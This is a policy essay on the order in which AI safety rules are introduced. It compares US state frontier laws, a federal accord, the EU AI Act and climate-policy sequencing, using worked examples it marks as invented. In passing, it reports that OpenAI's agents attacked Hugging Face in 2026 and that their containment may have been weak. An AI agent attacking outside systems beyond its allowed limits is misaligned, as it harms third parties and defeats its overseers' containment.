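Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The table compares the accord with the audit duties in the laws and bills.

| | First audit | Penalty for not complying |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |
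| Illinois law | From 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Auditor hired within a year of enactment | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Auditor hired within a year of enactment | Up to $1 million a day |

The accord is a year ahead of Illinois and needs no vote in Congress, but a company that breaks its promise faces only embarrassment under the accord itself. State law could add legal consequences. If a company falsely told the public that independent auditors had checked its models, an attorney general could sue under an ordinary consumer protection law.

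Equivalence clauses could also strengthen the accord by making voluntary federal standards enforceable. If a federal agency issued the January control standards as guidance, Illinois could examine whether they were substantially equivalent to its own framework requirements. If they were, a developer that chose to rely on them would violate Illinois law by ignoring them. This would work only if the standards were specific enough for someone to tell whether a company had met them.

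### Whether overlapping rules waste safety effort

The number of state AI bills is a poor guide to what regulation costs developers, because most bills never pass and many have nothing to do with how developers train frontier models. Critics of state regulation often cite this number. FREOPP's *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State* (2026) counts 1,561 AI bills in 45 states by March. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what the three frontier laws together cost a developer, or of how much safety work they have displaced.

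The cost of an additional law depends mostly on how closely it resembles the existing ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $5 million a year complying with its first frontier law. If two more laws follow the same template and each adds $1 million, the total is $7 million. If each requires entirely separate work and adds $5 million, the total is $15 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that faces the heavier duties, those totals are 1.4 and 3 percent of revenue. For a company with $50 billion, $15 million is 0.03 percent. This example suggests that a large developer can afford three similar laws and that a shared template saves a smaller one a useful amount.

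Skilled staff are harder to find than money. The people who understand an incident well enough to report it are often the ones trying to contain it, and a 72-hour deadline may fall while they are still doing so. Sending the same short report to three offices instead of one takes little extra time, but answering follow-up questions from all three could take much more. The states could reduce this burden by agreeing on one form and one office to ask the first questions.

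The three state laws have no obvious conflicts over frameworks, audits or deadlines, because a developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest in each case. International rules are more likely to conflict. If the United States repeated its June order while the European AI Office was asking to test the same model, as the AI Act allows, the developer could not give European officials access without breaking American law. Export officials could prevent this conflict by exempting foreign regulators from the order.

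The strain on regulators is a better argument for a federal role, but Congress can build a federal regulator without removing the state laws. Bullock argues that no state can match federal agencies in technical expertise or experience of writing complex rules. Three state offices that each hire a few specialists may all be too small to check a developer's claims. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models.

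A second enforcer is most valuable when the first chooses not to act. Suppose the federal government responds to a violation with a firm case 40 percent of the time, a weak case 20 percent of the time and no case 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that a state free to act would bring a firm case half the time, whatever the federal government did.

| Who can enforce | Chance of firm enforcement | Chance if the federal government never acts |
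|---|---|---|
| Federal government only | 40% | 0% |
| States, but only when there is no federal case | 60% | 50% |
| Both independently | 70% | 50% |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is close to the middle row. State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue for the same penalties, but not while a federal case over the same violation was under way. If the federal government sued after a state had, the state's case would pause and resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. This spares developers from defending two cases at once, but a weak federal case could block a strong state one. Congress could prevent that by letting the states join the federal case and object to a lenient settlement.

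## The order in which policies are introduced

Illinois will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and to undergo outside audits starting a year later. Auditors need a framework to check a company against, so the first requirement supports the second. Policy researchers use the term "sequencing" to mean introducing policies in a deliberate order, so that earlier ones make later ones possible or stronger. Most of their evidence comes from climate policy.

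### How early climate policies can prepare the way

Economists mostly regard a carbon price as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments have usually started with other policies. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) argue in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* that early support for clean technology makes stricter policy easier later, because it lowers costs and creates companies that want more climate policy. The political scientist Nina Kelsey calls this a "green spiral". As Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains, a larger clean energy industry brings political support for more ambitious policy, which makes the industry grow further.

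Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, describe four barriers that limit how strict a policy can be: its cost, opposition from those who would lose by it, weak institutions, and the risk that activity moves to places with laxer rules. In simplified form,

strictest feasible policy = min{B_cost, B_opposition, B_institutions, B_leakage}

Suppose that cost caps a carbon price at €20 a tonne, opposition caps it at €40, leakage at €50 and weak institutions at €60. A subsidy that makes clean technology cheap might raise the cost cap to €80, but opposition would still keep the price at or below €40. Training more officials at that point would not allow a higher price.

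In 2000, Germany began guaranteeing fixed prices to the owners of wind and solar plants. Solar power then needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour, but by 2017 large solar plants needed only around €70. Pahle and colleagues report that manufacturers and new investors formed a lasting coalition behind the scheme. The government also reduced opposition by exempting more than 2,100 companies, at least partly, from the surcharge that funded the scheme. These companies used about a quarter of the country's electricity. Germany raised its renewable power targets several times, and in 2021 it introduced a national carbon price of €25 a tonne on heating and road fuels.

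The scheme set no limit on new plants, and the surcharge rose from about €36 to €53 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013. After public criticism, the government moved towards auctions. Subsidies are hard to withdraw once companies depend on them, and Meckling and colleagues list this kind of lock-in among the main risks of sequencing.

Pahle and colleagues require a researcher who makes a claim about sequencing to identify a barrier, explain how an earlier policy lowered it and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. The German case meets the first two requirements fairly well. The third is harder to meet, because world markets later drove most of the fall in solar costs, and German power stations had joined the European carbon market in 2005, when solar power was still expensive.

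*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) looks for this pattern in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. The countries that adopted a national carbon price did so after almost every other type of instrument, on average 5 to 18 years later. Those with more policies already in place also tended to set a higher price. This fits the theory, but a government that already planned a carbon price might have adopted other policies first to soften the price's effect. The sample leaves out Denmark, Finland, Norway, Poland and Sweden because of incomplete data, and all five had carbon taxes by the early 1990s, so a long preparation is not always necessary. More recent adopters appear to have started with fewer policies, perhaps because they could learn from other countries.

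An early policy may also depend on later ones for much of its benefit. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, a release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), recommended closing some German coal plants first and raising the carbon price over the following decade. Without the higher carbon price, the waterbed effect could undo much of the benefit of the closures. The OECD's *Packaging and sequencing policies for more effective climate action* treats the choice of instruments and their order as separate decisions. It lists raising awareness and involving citizens among the measures that can prepare for later policies.

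### When a mild policy reduces support for a strict one

An early policy could also have the opposite effect if it makes people feel that the problem is under control. Six experiments published in 2019 tested this with a $40-a-ton carbon tax and a green energy "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the first three experiments, some could only adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could also choose the nudge, alone or together with the tax. The last row of the table comes from a later experiment that instead varied the order of the questions, with graduates of a public policy school as participants.

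| Participants and conditions | Support for the tax without the nudge, or asked first | Support for the tax with the nudge, or asked after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| About 400 people, same description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| About 400 people, costs of the tax emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 people, costs emphasised | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 people, nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
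| About 320 public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |

The differences in the second and third rows are small enough to be due to chance. The pension result suggests that people treated the green nudge as a substitute for the tax and were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies. In a further experiment, telling people how little the nudge would achieve raised support for the tax from 60 to 72 percent and did not significantly change support for the nudge. Asking about the tax first did not make people less willing to adopt the nudge.

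In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is that policies aimed at individuals compete with systemic reforms for the limited attention of the public and policymakers.

In *Behavioral Science in the Administrative State*, Sunstein (2023) replies that survey answers are weak evidence of how governments make laws. He worked on more than 2,000 regulations in the US government and knows of no case in which a measure aimed at individuals stopped a systemic one. Countries that adopted nudges against smoking, for example, also adopted cigarette taxes and restrictions on smoking in public. This is one official's experience, and an official might not notice when a measure aimed at individuals keeps a systemic one from being proposed. But it weakens the claim that crowding out is a major obstacle.

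Later experiments also cast doubt on how general the effect is. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) showed different mixtures of lifestyle measures and government policies to 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and just over 600 members of the Australian public. The mixture made no significant difference to their support for government policies. Participants rated a list of measures instead of choosing between a nudge and a tax, so this was not a direct replication. *Green investing and political behavior* reports that, in an experiment around a Swiss referendum, climate-conscious investing did not erode support for climate regulation.

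The effect therefore seems most likely when two policies look like alternatives and people overestimate the milder one. Raimi (2022) recommends saying accurately how much a measure achieves and presenting it as a step towards a larger goal. An AI transparency law, for example, could state that publishing a safety framework does not establish that a model is safe, and could set a date for considering audits.

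Nobody appears to have tested crowding out with AI laws, although the experiment would be simple. Researchers could ask half the participants about a transparency law and then a licensing law, and ask the other half in the reverse order. Members of Congress proposed licensing in 2026, the first year SB 53 was in force, so transparency laws have evidently not ended interest in stricter ones. But the summer's incidents may have outweighed any crowding out.

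### What companies do before a rule takes effect

Announcing later policies in advance gives companies time to prepare, but it also lets them act before the rules apply. In 2021, the economists Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl showed that some climate policies announced in advance could increase total emissions under the EU's carbon market.

Suppose a country announces a coal closure that will free 100 permits in ten years, after the market's reserve has stopped taking in permits. Companies now expect permits to be cheaper later, so they save fewer and emit 60 tonnes more today. If the reserve would have cancelled half of the permits they no longer save, 30 more permits remain available. Other companies can also use the 100 permits the closure frees, so the closure does not offset this increase, and total emissions rise by 30 tonnes. The same closure today, without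 warning, would add to the surplus and lead the reserve to cancel more permits.

Buyers of AI chips have behaved similarly. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, worried about new American export controls, had ordered $1 billion worth of Nvidia A800 chips, about 100,000 of them, for delivery that year and another $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. The United States extended its controls to the A800 in October 2023. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 A800s could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about three months, though these chips were divided among four companies.

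Chinese companies also bought chipmaking machines ahead of new Dutch export restrictions due in January 2024. Bloomberg reported that their imports of lithography equipment from the Netherlands reached about $1.1 billion in December 2023, roughly ten times the figure a year earlier.

Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere in 2023, so not all of these purchases were stockpiling. A better estimate of stockpiling would compare Chinese companies' orders with those of similar companies that faced no controls. Stockpiled chips lose value as faster ones appear, so stockpiling probably delays a control's effect more than it cancels it. Governments can avoid a rush of orders by imposing controls without notice, but exporters then have no time to set up the checks that the rules require.

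A developer might release a model early to avoid a coming safety rule. The EU AI Act gave developers two more years to comply for general-purpose models already on the market by 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so the extra time was evidently not enough to make the company release it a week earlier. A licensing rule might create a stronger incentive to release early, especially for developers that publish their models' weights. A legislature can reduce this incentive by applying duties to models regardless of their release date, though this would not help with copies that people have already downloaded.

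### Transparency, then audits, then licensing

The case for introducing AI rules gradually is that each stage would produce something the next one needs. Transparency and reporting laws would give officials incident data and written commitments from developers. Auditors could use the data to decide what to look for, and could check each company's conduct against its commitments. Several years of audits would produce trained auditors and show which tests predict problems. A licensing agency could then base its decisions on tested standards and hire experienced people to apply them. Without those standards and people, the agency could lose the political support it needs after a few badly judged license refusals.

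The number of qualified auditors limits how soon an audit duty can cover every developer. Suppose that a country has 30 developers, that each needs a permanent team of ten auditors, and that the country has 30 qualified people, a number that can double every year. It would have enough auditors for six developers after one year and for all 30 after about three years and four months. If the duty covered all 30 from the first day, each would get one auditor instead of ten. These figures are invented, but present teams are small. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six working on OpenAI.

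Waiting for more auditors before requiring any audits may not work, because people learn to audit frontier developers by doing it, and companies train auditors when someone will pay for audits. Requiring audits of the largest developers first would create demand for auditors without requiring more of them than are available.

Early AI rules may produce less political support than early climate policies did. Germany's scheme paid thousands of investors, who then had a reason to defend it, whereas a requirement to publish a safety framework does not pay anyone. Audit requirements come closer to creating this kind of support, because auditors and insurers may profit from stricter rules. But auditors might also defend a form of audit that is no longer useful, as companies can defend an outdated subsidy.

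The first stage is also producing less information than the argument assumes. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack to the European AI Office, and the Hugging Face attack may have fallen outside California's definition of a reportable incident. California's first public summary of incident reports under SB 53 is not due until 2027. If legislators wait for this data before requiring audits, a weak reporting rule could delay every later stage.

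### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California tried the stricter approach first. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

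Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He also argued that it "could give the public a false sense of security", which is close to the crowding-out argument. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It kept the compute threshold but dropped the requirements for audits and a shutdown capability.

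By late 2026, his administration was recommending independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, which would bring back much of the vetoed bill. This looks like successful sequencing, but it does not yet pass Pahle and colleagues' test. Stricter rules faced a barrier in 2024 because many AI companies opposed SB 1047 and officials had little experience of regulating them. SB 53 may have lowered that barrier by giving the state a reporting office and legal definitions to amend. However, the Hugging Face attack could explain the administration's change of position equally well, and the stricter rules were still only proposals in early December.

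Comparing California with a similar state that had no frontier law when the attack happened would help separate these explanations. If that state's legislators moved towards audits just as quickly, SB 53 probably made little difference. Illinois is a possible case, since it adopted audits without first having a transparency law of its own. But its legislators could copy California's text, so they still benefited from the first stage.

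A drawback of the gradual route was that it delayed mandatory audits. SB 1047 would have required them starting in 2026, the year OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Illinois will be the first state to require them, in 2028. An audit in early 2026 might have found weaknesses in how OpenAI contained its agents, though the first audits under a new law could also have missed them.

### Europe's moving deadlines

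The EU scheduled all its stages in one law, the AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 with a separate starting date for each group of duties. Legislators therefore did not have to find a new majority for each stage. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, then delayed two of the stages, as the National Law Review reported that month.

| Duties | Original start | Current start |
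|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of these models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The Act had set the start date without ensuring that the standards would be finished first, so companies faced duties they did not know how to meet. The Commission first proposed to start the duties once it had confirmed that suitable standards or guidance were available, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. The final law dropped that condition and starts the duties on the two dates.

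A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the standards may not be ready by then. Waiting until the standards are ready avoids this problem, but it gives companies that help write them a reason to work slowly. The Commission's proposal, which combined this condition with a final deadline, would have limited both risks.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date, unless their design later changes significantly, so the sixteen-month delay also allows more systems to qualify for the exemption. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, and may take the next deadline less seriously. The delay has little effect on developers of the most advanced models, because their main duties under the Act were already in force.

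### If AI advances faster than the rules

The strongest objection to a gradual sequence is that AI may become dangerous before the last stage begins. Even a sequence as fast as the quickest in climate policy would take about six years. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every 8 to 16 months, it falls 23- to 512-fold in that time. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations at the start would need at most about 4 × 10²⁴ at the end, well below the European threshold.

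Whether to introduce policies gradually or push for strict rules now depends on when the harm would occur and what happens if a strict bill fails. Suppose that transparency rules alone would prevent 5 units of harm a year, transparency with audits would prevent 15, and a full set of rules including licensing would prevent 50. The gradual route starts with transparency, adds audits after two years, and has a 60 percent chance of adding licensing after four. A bill for the full set has a 30 percent chance of passing now.

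| Strategy | Harm prevented in the first four years | Harm prevented in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual route | 40 | 184 |
| Strict bill now, with nothing later if it fails | 60 | 120 |
| Strict bill now, with the gradual route a year later if it fails | 78 | 224 |

The gradual route does best only in the long run, and only if a failed strict bill ends the chance of passing anything else. California's experience was closer to the last row, since SB 53 came a year after the veto. The example favours the strict bill by assuming that a licensing agency could do its job well from the first day. If licensing without trained auditors prevented only 15 units a year, the gradual route would do better than the strict bill in the second row even in the first four years.

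### Rules that tighten automatically

One proposal is to pass the strict rule now but let it take effect only when a model reaches a dangerous capability. For example, a law could require a licence for any model that can carry out a major cyberattack without human help. Supporters of licensing would not have to win another vote in an emergency, and opponents who doubt that such models will appear soon would have less to lose by agreeing.

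AI companies have used this approach voluntarily. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The commitment worked even though the tests were inconclusive. But companies can rewrite their commitments. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

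A law is harder to change, but someone still has to decide when the condition has been met. As with any duty that depends on a capability test, developers have a reason to test carelessly. A government institute or an independent auditor would have less reason to do so, but would need access before release and enough staff to run the tests. The law could also apply the stricter duties unless the developer can show that the model lacks the capability. This would catch more of the dangerous models but would also restrict some harmless ones.

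Automatic rules have a mixed record in climate policy. Switzerland's carbon levy on heating fuels rises when the country misses emissions targets. It rose from 12 francs a tonne in 2008 to 120 in 2022. The last increase came after emissions had fallen 31 percent from their 1990 level instead of the required 33. Officials only had to compare two numbers and charge a rate that the law already allowed. In 2021, however, voters rejected a law that would have raised the maximum to 210 francs.

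Germany's rule required more judgement. If a sector such as transport exceeded its yearly emissions limit, the responsible ministry had three months to propose corrective measures. Transport exceeded its limit in 2021, and the government's independent experts found the ministry's proposals far too weak. The sector exceeded its limit again in the following years, and in 2024 parliament replaced the yearly rule for each sector with a looser one for the whole economy. Independent measurement identified the excess emissions, but the rule left the response to a ministry that did not want to make large cuts.

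AI capability is harder to measure than emissions, so an automatic rule for AI will probably need more judgement than the Swiss levy. Legislators can still specify the consequence in advance, such as a ban on release until an outside auditor has approved the model's safeguards. An automatic rule can remove the wait for a vote, but training auditors and testing standards will take time, so that work has to begin before any model meets the condition.
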